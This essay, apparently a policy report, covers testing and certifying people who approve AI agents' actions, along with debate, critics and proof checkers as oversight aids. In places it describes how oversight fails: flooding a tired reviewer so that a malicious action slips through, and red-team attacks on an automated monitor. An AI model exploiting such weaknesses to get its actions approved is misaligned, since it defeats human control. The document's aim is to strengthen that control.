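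A second reviewer is the main alternative. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known test cases to a screener's workload was no better at finding cancers than having two people screen. But a second overseer would cost much more and might miss the same actions as the first.

### Awareness, coaching and leaks

Unlike Anthropic's testers, a candidate for a certificate knows exactly what to look for, so her score is closer to the best she can do than to what she usually does. An employer could compare it with the share of seeded errors she catches during ordinary work. If she caught 95% in the exam and 50% on the job, another course on dangerous commands probably wouldn't help much, and the employer should look at her workload and the number of prompts she has to answer.

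Even on the job, she may learn to recognise the seeded errors. Some airport screeners can tell that an image is artificial, and Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could start looking for flaws in the projection instead of threats. She might likewise recognise a seeded command by a file name that doesn't exist in the project or a style the agent never uses. Before using a seeded error, its author could mix it with real commands and ask a few engineers to pick out the fake.

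Coaching is harmless when it teaches a skill that overseers need, such as checking which database a command will reach. It becomes a problem when candidates learn patterns in the test, for example that the harmful prompt usually comes after a long quiet period. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, faced a similar problem when it tested Anthropic's automated reviewer. Apollo showed Anthropic one set of attacks and kept another set secret. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, it caught about half of the secret attacks that it had previously missed, so the improvements worked on more than the attacks Anthropic had seen. Designers of a test for overseers could keep whole types of error out of the training material for the same reason.

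Leaked items can quickly make a test worthless. If 15 of the 29 errors leak, a candidate has to find only the other 14. Someone who catches 90% of errors without help would then pass 23% of the time instead of 5%. Peh and colleagues recommend publishing what a test covers but not its questions or answers. They also describe making many versions of an item by changing details that shouldn't affect its difficulty, though each version needs its own check because a trivial change can alter how an AI model responds. Adding some new errors to every sitting would help reveal a leak, since a candidate who has seen the old ones should do much worse on the new ones.

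A test can go out of date even if it stays secret. Seeded errors that imitate one model's mistakes may not resemble its successor's. Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a new version of the test. If the newer model rarely makes crude mistakes, overseers could keep getting excellent scores on crude errors while missing the subtler ones it does make. Inventing nastier errors may not solve this. Anthropic warns that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, and that the automated reviewer's 7% miss rate on them doesn't apply to real use.

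The most realistic errors would be harmful actions that the new model has attempted. Automated searches and incident reports would turn up some, but mostly the kinds that are easy to notice. To get an unbiased sample, engineers would have to check ordinary actions at random. At an illustrative rate of one harmful action in 10,000, they would need to check about 290,000 actions to find 29.

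## Supervised practice, limited permissions and renewal for overseers

Passing a test shows what an overseer can do when she expects trouble. Her employer would still want to check her decisions on real work before relying on them, much as a hospital has a proctor watch a surgeon's first robotic operations.

### The first few hundred decisions

A colleague would learn very little about a new overseer's competence by watching her work. A proctor can see a surgeon tear tissue, but an overseer mostly reads, and a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not she read the command. Frequent agreement with an experienced colleague is also weak evidence, because two people who each approved 97% of requests at random would agree about 94% of the time.

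It would be better for a second reviewer to judge each request from the same evidence as the new overseer, without seeing her decision, and for the action to run only if both approve. A reviewer who knew that she had approved might just look for reasons to agree. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, similarly recommend that trainee surgeons make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then explain any difference. Their article is an editorial, and they haven't tested the idea.

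The second reviewer can also protect people by refusing an action, which stops it. Many surgical proctors don't have that power. Reviewers should have passed the same test as the overseers they check. For the first group, before anyone is certified, the employer could pick the highest scorers as reviewers.

When a new overseer and the reviewer disagree about a request, it should wait while each writes down a reason, before they talk. Suppose an agent asks to restart a database server, and the new overseer approves but the reviewer refuses. If three other teams use the server and the new overseer never checked, she missed a fact, which should count against her. If both knew about the other teams and differed only on whether a two-minute interruption was acceptable, the person responsible for the server should decide, and the company should write a rule for next time. Sometimes the reviewer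 will be the one who missed something, and the record should show that too.

Many disagreements may be about how much risk to accept. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the roles was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers did. But an employer that treated every disagreement with a reviewer as a mistake could select overseers who share that reviewer's tolerance for risk.

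Both people can also approve something harmful. At the earlier illustrative rate of one harmful action in 10,000, 500 real requests have only a 5% chance of including one, so the employer should add seeded errors during supervised practice. After 500 decisions, the second reviewer could check a random sample of one in 20. The 500 is as arbitrary as a hospital's five proctored cases and should be a minimum. The employer should decide whether to end supervision based on the missed facts and missed seeded errors.

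### What a permission covers

Hospitals grant clinicians privileges for particular procedures. Nuclear regulators are stricter, and the US Code of Federal Regulations limits a reactor operator's licence to one facility and to the controls that the licence names. An employer could similarly limit an overseer's permission by domain, severity, agent and tools. Here is how that might work for an engineer who maintains an online shop.

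| Limit | She may approve | Someone else must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Changes to the shop's code in the test environment | Changes to the live shop or to other systems |
| Severity | Actions that her team can undo within an hour | Deletion of production data and anything else irreversible |
| Agent | The coding agent she was tested on | Another company's agent |
| Tools | File edits, test runs and the test database | Payments, customer email and control of user accounts |

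An engineer whose permission covers test systems but not production data can approve an agent's request to rebuild the test database. A request to delete old orders from the live database goes to an overseer with permission for production data, and the engineer never sees an "approve" button. The software should enforce this limit, since a busy engineer could easily forget it.

Some dangerous commands look like test work. A clean-up script might run in the test environment but contain the password to the live database, or a change to a shared settings file might reach the live shop automatically. The software should therefore route requests by what a command can affect. If the effect is unclear, it should send the request to someone with wider permission.

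These limits should apply only to approvals. Anyone who sees an agent doing harm should be able to refuse the action or stop the agent. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. For example, halting one halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. Everyone would therefore need training in how to stop agents safely.

### How many requests a person can review

A company might try to be careful by sending its overseers more actions to check. Turan's model shows how this could backfire. An automated guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person, whose chance of catching a dangerous one is

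r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, L − C))

where L is the number of requests the person has already reviewed and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to that point, 60% of dangerous actions after 45 requests, and 20% from 65 onwards. If the guard sends her too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it sends too much, she is tired by the time they arrive.

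| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, and it follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula leaves out breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but people in Anthropic's experiment did. About two thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a far higher share than an overseer would see at work. For these reasons, a company shouldn't copy the 64% or the 72%.

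In the simulation, an attacker can also exploit a tired overseer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack keeps failing until there are about 100 harmless actions.

An employer could use seeded errors to find its own limit, by comparing how many each overseer catches early and late in a shift. If, for example, detection drops after 40 requests, the limit should be below 40. Requests above the limit should wait or go to a colleague, because if the software approved them automatically, an attacker could get a request approved just by filling the queue.

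### When the model or the screen changes

Surgeons who change robots face a problem similar to that of overseers who change agents. *Transitioning to da Vinci Xi for colorectal cancer surgery* (Massias, Vadhwana and colleagues, 2025) followed four surgeons at an English hospital through their first 102 bowel cancer operations with the da Vinci Xi. Three had already used another robot, Versius. The study compared each surgeon's operating times with the average for all four using CUSUM, a running total of the differences from that average.

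Previous experience helped some surgeons much more than others. In operations to remove the right side of the colon, two of the Versius users were keeping up with the average by their second or third case. The third fell 162 minutes behind over 12 cases and never caught up, but needed only two cases to catch up in operations to remove the rectum and anus. The surgeon who was new to robots was still 279 minutes behind on right-sided colon operations when the study ended.

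Massias and colleagues think that console skills may transfer between robots, and the results of the two fast surgeons fit that idea. But only one surgeon lacked robotic experience, and some of the results rest on two or three operations. The study also compares each surgeon with the group's average, so a surgeon who has always been slow looks like one who is still learning. It gives stronger evidence that hospitals should check each surgeon after a change of robot than that Versius experience shortens learning by a particular number of cases.

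Harris and colleagues propose that surgeons learn a common core of robotic skills and then train separately on each machine. An overseer's certificate could likewise have one part for skills that are useful with any agent, such as checking which database a command will reach, and another for details of a particular agent, such as where it hides the contents of a script.

#### Pilots and reactor operators

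Aviation already separates general skill from skill with a particular machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Clarification of the PIC Proficiency Check Requirements of 14 C.F.R. § 61.58* (2016) that captains of jets and of aircraft needing more than one pilot must pass a check in any such aircraft every 12 months and a check in the type they fly every 24 months. A pilot who had just earned a type rating, the qualification for one type of aircraft, on the Gulfstream G280 had therefore met the 12-month requirement for the smaller G150 but still needed a recent check in the G150.

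Pilots don't have to repeat all their training for every new aircraft model. *AC 120-53C* (2025) describes how an FAA board evaluates aircraft and sets the minimum training, including training on the differences between models. The Federal Register (2007) gives the example of the Airbus A320, A330 and A340, which handle so similarly that recent flying in one could count towards the recent-flying requirement for another.

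The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can underestimate a software change. Faulty activation of its flight-control software, MCAS, led to two crashes that killed 346 people. After the crashes, an FAA draft added MCAS to ground training but required no simulator session, according to AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements*. AIN (2020) reported that a later draft required every pilot to experience MCAS activation in a full-flight simulator. The *737 FSB Report* (2022) specifies training for a numbered version of the flight-control software. According to *N 8900.569*, the FAA also added simulator training for pilots of the previous 737 generation because some of its systems were similar.

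The FAA must now include airline pilots with different levels of experience when it evaluates training for new airliners, according to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Before adopting a new agent, a company could similarly test it with a few ordinary overseers instead of asking its best engineer whether the change seems important.

Reactor operators have to stay in practice as well as pass tests. They must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming work. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written exam as part of a retraining programme that lasts at most two years. The training includes annual practice with rare emergencies such as a loss of coolant, usually on a simulator. An AI overseer who hasn't seen a harmful command for months also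 needs practice with rare events.

#### A short check or a full retest

AI companies release new models every few months, so cancelling every certificate at each update would be impractical. A fixed two-year renewal, however, would miss several model changes. A workable rule would base renewal on how an update changes the overseer's job.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Bug fix or new wording that affects neither the agent's actions nor the evidence shown | A written notice |
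| New model with the same tools and screen | A short check |
| New screen that shows the same evidence in a different place | A short check |
| New tool that allows a new kind of harm, such as sending payments | Training and a full test for that permission |
| New screen that removes or summarises evidence the overseer used to read | A full retest |
| Trial overseers miss clearly more of the new model's errors | A full retest for everyone |

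A short check might include 10 seeded errors among 100 prompts and require the overseer to catch at least eight. It would take about 55 minutes at 33 seconds a prompt. Someone who catches 95% of errors would pass 99% of the time, and someone whose detection rate had fallen to 50% would pass only 5% of the time. But someone who catches 80% would still pass about two times in three. The check can detect a collapse in performance but not a moderate decline, so the employer would still need regular full tests and seeded errors during ordinary work.

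Some agents update without warning. Until the overseers have taken the check, the employer could keep the old version running or require two people to approve high-severity actions.

### Skills that may fade

An overseer could pass every check on the new model while losing the skills she had before she started using AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

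*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to find growths. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, and the researchers compared only examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

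Doctors who got used to the AI's help may have looked less carefully without it. But the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other factors, but could not adjust for every difference between the patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that inspection time could have had a large effect on the result.

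Another figure in the study makes deskilling look less certain. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they began using it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, unless using the AI made doctors worse even while it was helping them.

A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although some of the less experienced doctors did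 few examinations in the last period.

The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention may disappear once people stop using AI. That would do little to help an employer whose overseers work with agents all year.

#### Working without AI

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, recommends that employers require regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Vaishya and Vaish want periodic "AI-off" assessments for surgeons. Overseers of coding agents could, for example, spend half a day a month writing and debugging code unaided. This may help, since advanced programmers caught many more of an agent's hidden errors than beginners did in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

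The Polish study is awkward evidence for this remedy, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If their skill really declined, it did so despite plenty of unaided work. Practice might need feedback to help. For example, an overseer could judge an action herself and then compare her reasons with an expert's. An employer could give half of its overseers this practice for six months and see whether they catch more seeded errors than the rest.

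### Who should issue the certificate

The organisations that could certify overseers have different strengths, and none has everything a good certifier needs.

| Certifier | Knowledge | Incentives | Incident data | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Knows the work and the person, but may know little about testing | Pays for accidents, but needs enough overseers to keep work moving | Sees its own incidents and near misses | Can remove a permission within minutes |
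| AI vendor | Knows the model's weaknesses and planned changes | Sells more if customers qualify easily | May see failures at many customers, if contracts allow it | Can block a customer, at the cost of lost sales |
| Insurer | Knows what accidents cost, but needs outside experts to test people | Loses money on claims, but may accept cheap paperwork | Sees claims and few near misses | Can refuse to cover the company |
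| Independent body | Can hire testing experts and compare employers | Fairly neutral, unless it depends on candidates' fees | Sees only what companies report | Can withdraw a certificate, which matters if employers or the law require one |

Harris and colleagues argue that independent bodies should certify surgeons who use robots, because robot makers would have a conflict of interest. AI vendors would have the same conflict if they certified overseers, but they should still tell certifiers how each new model tends to fail. Insurers may be best at getting companies to act at all. One insurer got Johns Hopkins to act by threatening to stop covering robotic surgery there.

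The nuclear industry divides the work sensibly between plant and regulator. The plant develops the retraining programme and usually gives the tests. The regulator has to approve the programme, can ask to see the tests and can test operators itself. For AI, the employer could likewise run the tests and suspend people, while an independent body sets the pass marks, keeps some seeded errors secret and retests a random sample of overseers. The outside tests could then expose a company that passed nearly everybody.

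### Staff time for a team of 20

The following estimate covers the first year for 20 new overseers, each working 220 eight-hour days, with four changes of model. All inputs are assumptions except the 33 seconds per prompt, which comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

| Task | Assumption | Hours for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 8 hours each | 160 |
| Full test | 290 prompts each | 53 |
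| Second reviewer's time | 500 decisions for each new overseer | 92 |
| Resolving disagreements | 6% of those decisions, 15 minutes of staff time each | 150 |
| Short checks | Four each, with 100 prompts | 73 |
| Seeded errors during work | One a day, 1 minute each with feedback | 73 |
| Writing and checking seeded errors | 289 errors, 1 hour each | 289 |
| Records and administration | 2 hours a week for 50 weeks | 100 |
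| **Total** | | **990** |

That is about 2.8% of the team's working time. In later years, without the initial training and supervised practice, the total would fall to about 590 hours, or 1.7%. Four hours a month of work without AI would add 960 hours, though the overseers would still do useful work in that time.

Replacing all four short checks with full retests would add only about 140 hours of testing, plus 76 hours to write more errors. This estimate holds only if someone can write realistic errors for each new model in about an hour apiece. If each error took five hours, the first-year total would more than double.

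Small companies would have a harder time because writing the errors and keeping the records would take 389 hours whether the team had 20 people or three. For three people, that is about 7% of their working time. Small companies would probably need to buy tests from an independent body or share the work with other companies.

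## AI work that no available overseer can judge

Certifying an overseer's competence requires somebody who can recognise correct decisions and score the candidate against them. This is easy when the test uses deliberately planted errors, because whoever planted them knows the answers. Without a reliable answer key, a test can score a less competent candidate above a more competent one. If an examiner has the wrong answer for 5 of 50 requests, a candidate who judges all 50 correctly scores 45, while one who makes the same 5 mistakes as the examiner and no others scores 50.

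An examiner who knows the subject may still not have time to inspect the work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had ten minutes to check each court case, and the software marked any requirement they hadn't finished checking as satisfied. The experiment used this rule only to handle missing answers, but an organisation with the same rule would approve work because nobody had time to check it.

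Sometimes an examiner can't yet know the right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude offered steep discounts and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, and the business had lost money by the end of the month. Many of the discounts might have looked reasonable to someone approving them one at a time. An examiner could have graded those approvals then, but other mistakes, such as a poor database design, might take years to show.

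### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics should be among the easier subjects to judge, since a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for research at this level.

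The model produces results much faster than people can check them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who needed a week per manuscript would take about 15 years to check all 722. Some would probably take longer than a week, such as a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function.

An examiner who wanted to certify mathematicians to check these papers could change a sign in a manuscript and see who notices. This would give her a detection rate for that kind of error. But if a candidate objected to some other line, she would have to work out whether this was a false alarm or a mistake in the original. She couldn't measure the false-alarm rate without knowing that the rest of the proof is right.

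About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If a paper's main theorem has a complete proof of this kind, nobody needs to search the argument for sign errors. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

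Lean itself can have bugs, and AI models have become good at finding them. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independent checkers, because two programs are unlikely to have the same bug. He also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

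The harder question is whether Lean has checked the theorem that people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as properly written but would reject any proof of it, so somebody would probably discover this mistake.

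Lean does not catch other mistakes. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* takes the claim that every prime above 2 is odd and adds the condition that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no numbers, but Lean accepts the proof because the logic is valid.

A formal theorem can also be correct but cover less than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a commutative algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and the post gives no reason to think the other Lean statements are wrong. As of mid-November, though, people still hadn't systematically compared them with the papers.

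The amount someone has to read for this comparison varies widely. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement of the 199-page zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses a standard library definition. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

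Lean therefore makes it possible to certify overseers for a narrower job, checking formal statements. An examiner who couldn't mark an overseer's review of a 199-page proof could still test whether she notices that a formal statement includes zero by mistake or has an impossible condition. The examiner would know which statements are wrong, and could include correct ones to measure false alarms.

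People still have to decide whether a theorem is important and whether the paper credits earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports a dispute over academic standards that no proof checker could resolve. Most work by AI agents also has no equivalent of Lean. A programmer can sometimes write a formal specification and prove that the code meets it, but someone has to judge whether the specification describes what users need.

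### AI debates, critics and smaller tasks

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

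*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned an adviser, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words.

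| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, one person decides | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, group decides by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The voting results come from grouping the answers of people who had read debates. In a separate analysis of people who met to discuss the question, 63.0% were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. An organisation that uses several overseers may therefore get better answers by collecting their votes separately than by holding a meeting.

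Debate seems to help, but the people in this experiment were still poor judges. After a debate, individuals were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had started below 50%, so part of the improvement could have come from people who dropped a wrong answer and guessed. Even with weighted voting, groups got about a third of their decisions wrong. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding which cases need another look but far too low for approving irreversible actions.

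An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did when judging claims about COVID-19. The benefit was largest, at 15.2%, for people who already held mainstream beliefs, which is a concern because overseers most need help when their starting assumptions are wrong. AI judges given human-like profiles scored 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for people.

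But using a weaker AI model as the judge doesn't always work. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

#### When a critic helps

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges. They compared five pairs of models with and without a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and didn't measurably change it in the other two.

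The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

This explanation is plausible, but five pairs of models and no human judges are too little evidence to treat it as a rule. A company could still check both conditions before giving its overseers a critic. It could compare the critic's answers with the overseers' on the same test items, then see whether the overseers open the file when the critic says that a command will delete live data. Earlier studies found that critics helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invented some problems.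 Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others in which every oversight method tested worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

How an assistant presents its findings also matters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites research in which reviewers avoided relying too heavily on an AI system when they saw its evidence but not its verdict. An overseer's screen could likewise show which database a command will reach but hide the automated reviewer's recommendation until she has decided.

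#### Dividing the work

Breaking a task into parts might let several specialists judge work that none of them could judge alone. Researchers tried this in 2021 by having people check summaries of short passages before an AI system combined them into a summary of a whole book. The method suits work whose parts are fairly independent. But in the earlier example of the agent that leaked invoice data, one person could have approved creating the file and another sending it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, it is still an open question which tasks can usefully be split.

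Specialists who can't solve a problem can also help by ruling out wrong answers. For example, a heart specialist might not know what a patient has but be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using this kind of feedback and reports that it made it possible to measure AI models accurately on finance and medical questions.

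A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists correctly rule out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. If the AI system's accuracy is A, it will choose the excluded option with probability

q = (1 − A) / 3, so A = 1 − 3q

A system that chooses excluded options 10% of the time is therefore right about 70% of the time. The specialists need nearly four times as many questions to estimate this as precisely as ordinary marking would. They also learn only the system's average accuracy, so an overseer who has to approve one treatment still doesn't know whether that treatment is right.

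#### Experiments with known answers

In all these experiments, the researchers know the correct answers, so they avoid the hardest problem, which is judging work that no available overseer can judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains a common design called sandwiching. A non-expert uses a new method to supervise a capable AI model, and the researchers compare the result with an expert supervisor's. If the method works, it may also help when no expert exists, but the experiment can't show that directly.

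There is little practical experience with these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also reports no known research on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### Legitimacy and blame

If nobody can judge an AI system's work, requiring a human overseer could do harm by making the system look safer than it is. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do what such policies expect of them. The policies still give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can say that a person makes the final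 decision.

A certificate could make this problem worse. A welfare office whose staff can't tell when an algorithm has wrongly flagged someone for fraud could still say that its overseers are certified. The certificate might show only that they completed a course and can find the override button, but the public would probably assume that they can catch the algorithm's mistakes.

The overseer may also take the blame when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

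One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a control-room light showed only that the system had signalled it to close. Official accounts put much of the blame on the operators. An AI overseer who approves a script after seeing only its file name is in a similar position. If she holds a certificate, her employer might find it even easier to argue that she should have known better. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

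The best reply is that a demanding test could expose this illusion. A welfare office could test its staff on 100 past cases with known outcomes. If they can't tell wrongful accusations from correct ones, the office has evidence that its human safeguard doesn't work and could refuse to deploy the algorithm. If nobody can assemble cases with reliable answers, the office should not claim that its staff can catch the algorithm's mistakes.

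This is compatible with much of Green's proposal. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt it. A performance test could supply some of that evidence. It wouldn't show whether the government should use the algorithm, since a policy can be unjust even when staff apply it accurately.

The reply also depends on what happens when overseers fail the test. A company that has already bought an AI system will be tempted to lower the pass mark or replace the hard questions. It should decide before the test which permissions the system will lose if too few people pass, and preferably let someone outside the project enforce that decision. Otherwise Green's objection stands, because the test would serve only to approve a system the company was going to use anyway.

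### Certifying the whole arrangement

Even an excellent overseer can fail because of a poor display or too many requests, so a company should test the whole arrangement as well as the person, including the display, the automated reviewer, the agent's permitted actions and the time available for each decision. In the invoice experiment, a better display raised the detection rate without anyone selecting or training better reviewers.

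| | Certificate for the person | Certificate for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Main measurement | Harmful and acceptable actions that she refuses | Harmful actions that run and acceptable actions that don't |
| Decision it supports | Whether she may do the job | Whether the agent may take certain actions |
| What ends it | A failed check or a long absence | A significant change to any part, such as the model, display or workload |
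| What it can miss | A bad display or an exhausting workload | One weak overseer in a good team |

A company needs test results for the oversight arrangement to decide whether to deploy an agent, and results for individual overseers to decide who should oversee it. The arrangement is harder to certify permanently because its parts will often change. An outside certifier also can't test it without access to the company's systems.

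Certifying the arrangement is particularly useful when nobody can judge the quality of the agent's work. Suppose an agent invents a pricing strategy that no one at a shop understands. The shop could let it set prices for only ten products, block sales below cost and end the trial if losses reach $500. The overseer has to confirm that the limits work and stop the agent if it reaches them, which she can do without judging the strategy. An examiner can test her on both tasks.

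This works only when the possible harm is limited and shows up soon enough. It wouldn't suit an agent that designs a drug whose side effects might appear after ten years, or one that publishes private data, which nobody can retrieve afterwards. If no one can judge such an action and no limit makes it safe, a competence certificate is not a good reason to allow it.

#### When a human check adds protection

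If an action needs approval from both an automated reviewer and a person, the share of harmful actions that run is

Share that runs = (share the automated reviewer misses) × (share of those that the person also misses)

Suppose an automated reviewer stops 90 of 100 harmful actions. A person who independently catches 80% of the other ten stops eight, so two run. If she instead reads the automated reviewer's summary and approves whatever it approved, all ten run. She could do well on an ordinary test either way, because the automated reviewer would catch most of the errors in it.

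An overseer adds the most protection when she has information the machine lacks. For example, an automated reviewer might approve a routine database update, but the overseer may know that the accounts team is closing its books that afternoon and can't tolerate an interruption. She can also add protection by reading the original file instead of an AI-written summary. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes another approach, which combines separate human and AI judgements based on which is likely to be better on each item.

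A second AI system may not provide an independent opinion either. Bauer models the chance of establishing that an AI system has failed as θ₀(1 − ξκ), where θ₀ is the chance if the checker doesn't rely on the same underlying model, ξ is how heavily it relies on that model, and κ is the share of errors that AI systems have in common. If θ₀ is 80%, the checker relies entirely on the same model, and half of the errors are shared, the chance falls to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula is an assumption. Bauer excludes cases with deterministic verification, such as a proof checker, because ξ is then close to zero.

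An overseer who asks an AI assistant to explain an AI agent's command could be misled if the assistant and the agent make the same mistake. If both are wrong about which database is live, the explanation will sound convincing and she will approve the command. Checking the database's address in the company's own records would be safer.

A company can measure what its overseers add by testing its review process with and without them on the same planted errors, including errors that the automated reviewer is known to miss. It should also count how many of the reviewer's wrong refusals the overseers correct. If the overseers change almost nothing, the company should treat its system as automated and allow the agent only the actions it would allow without human oversight.
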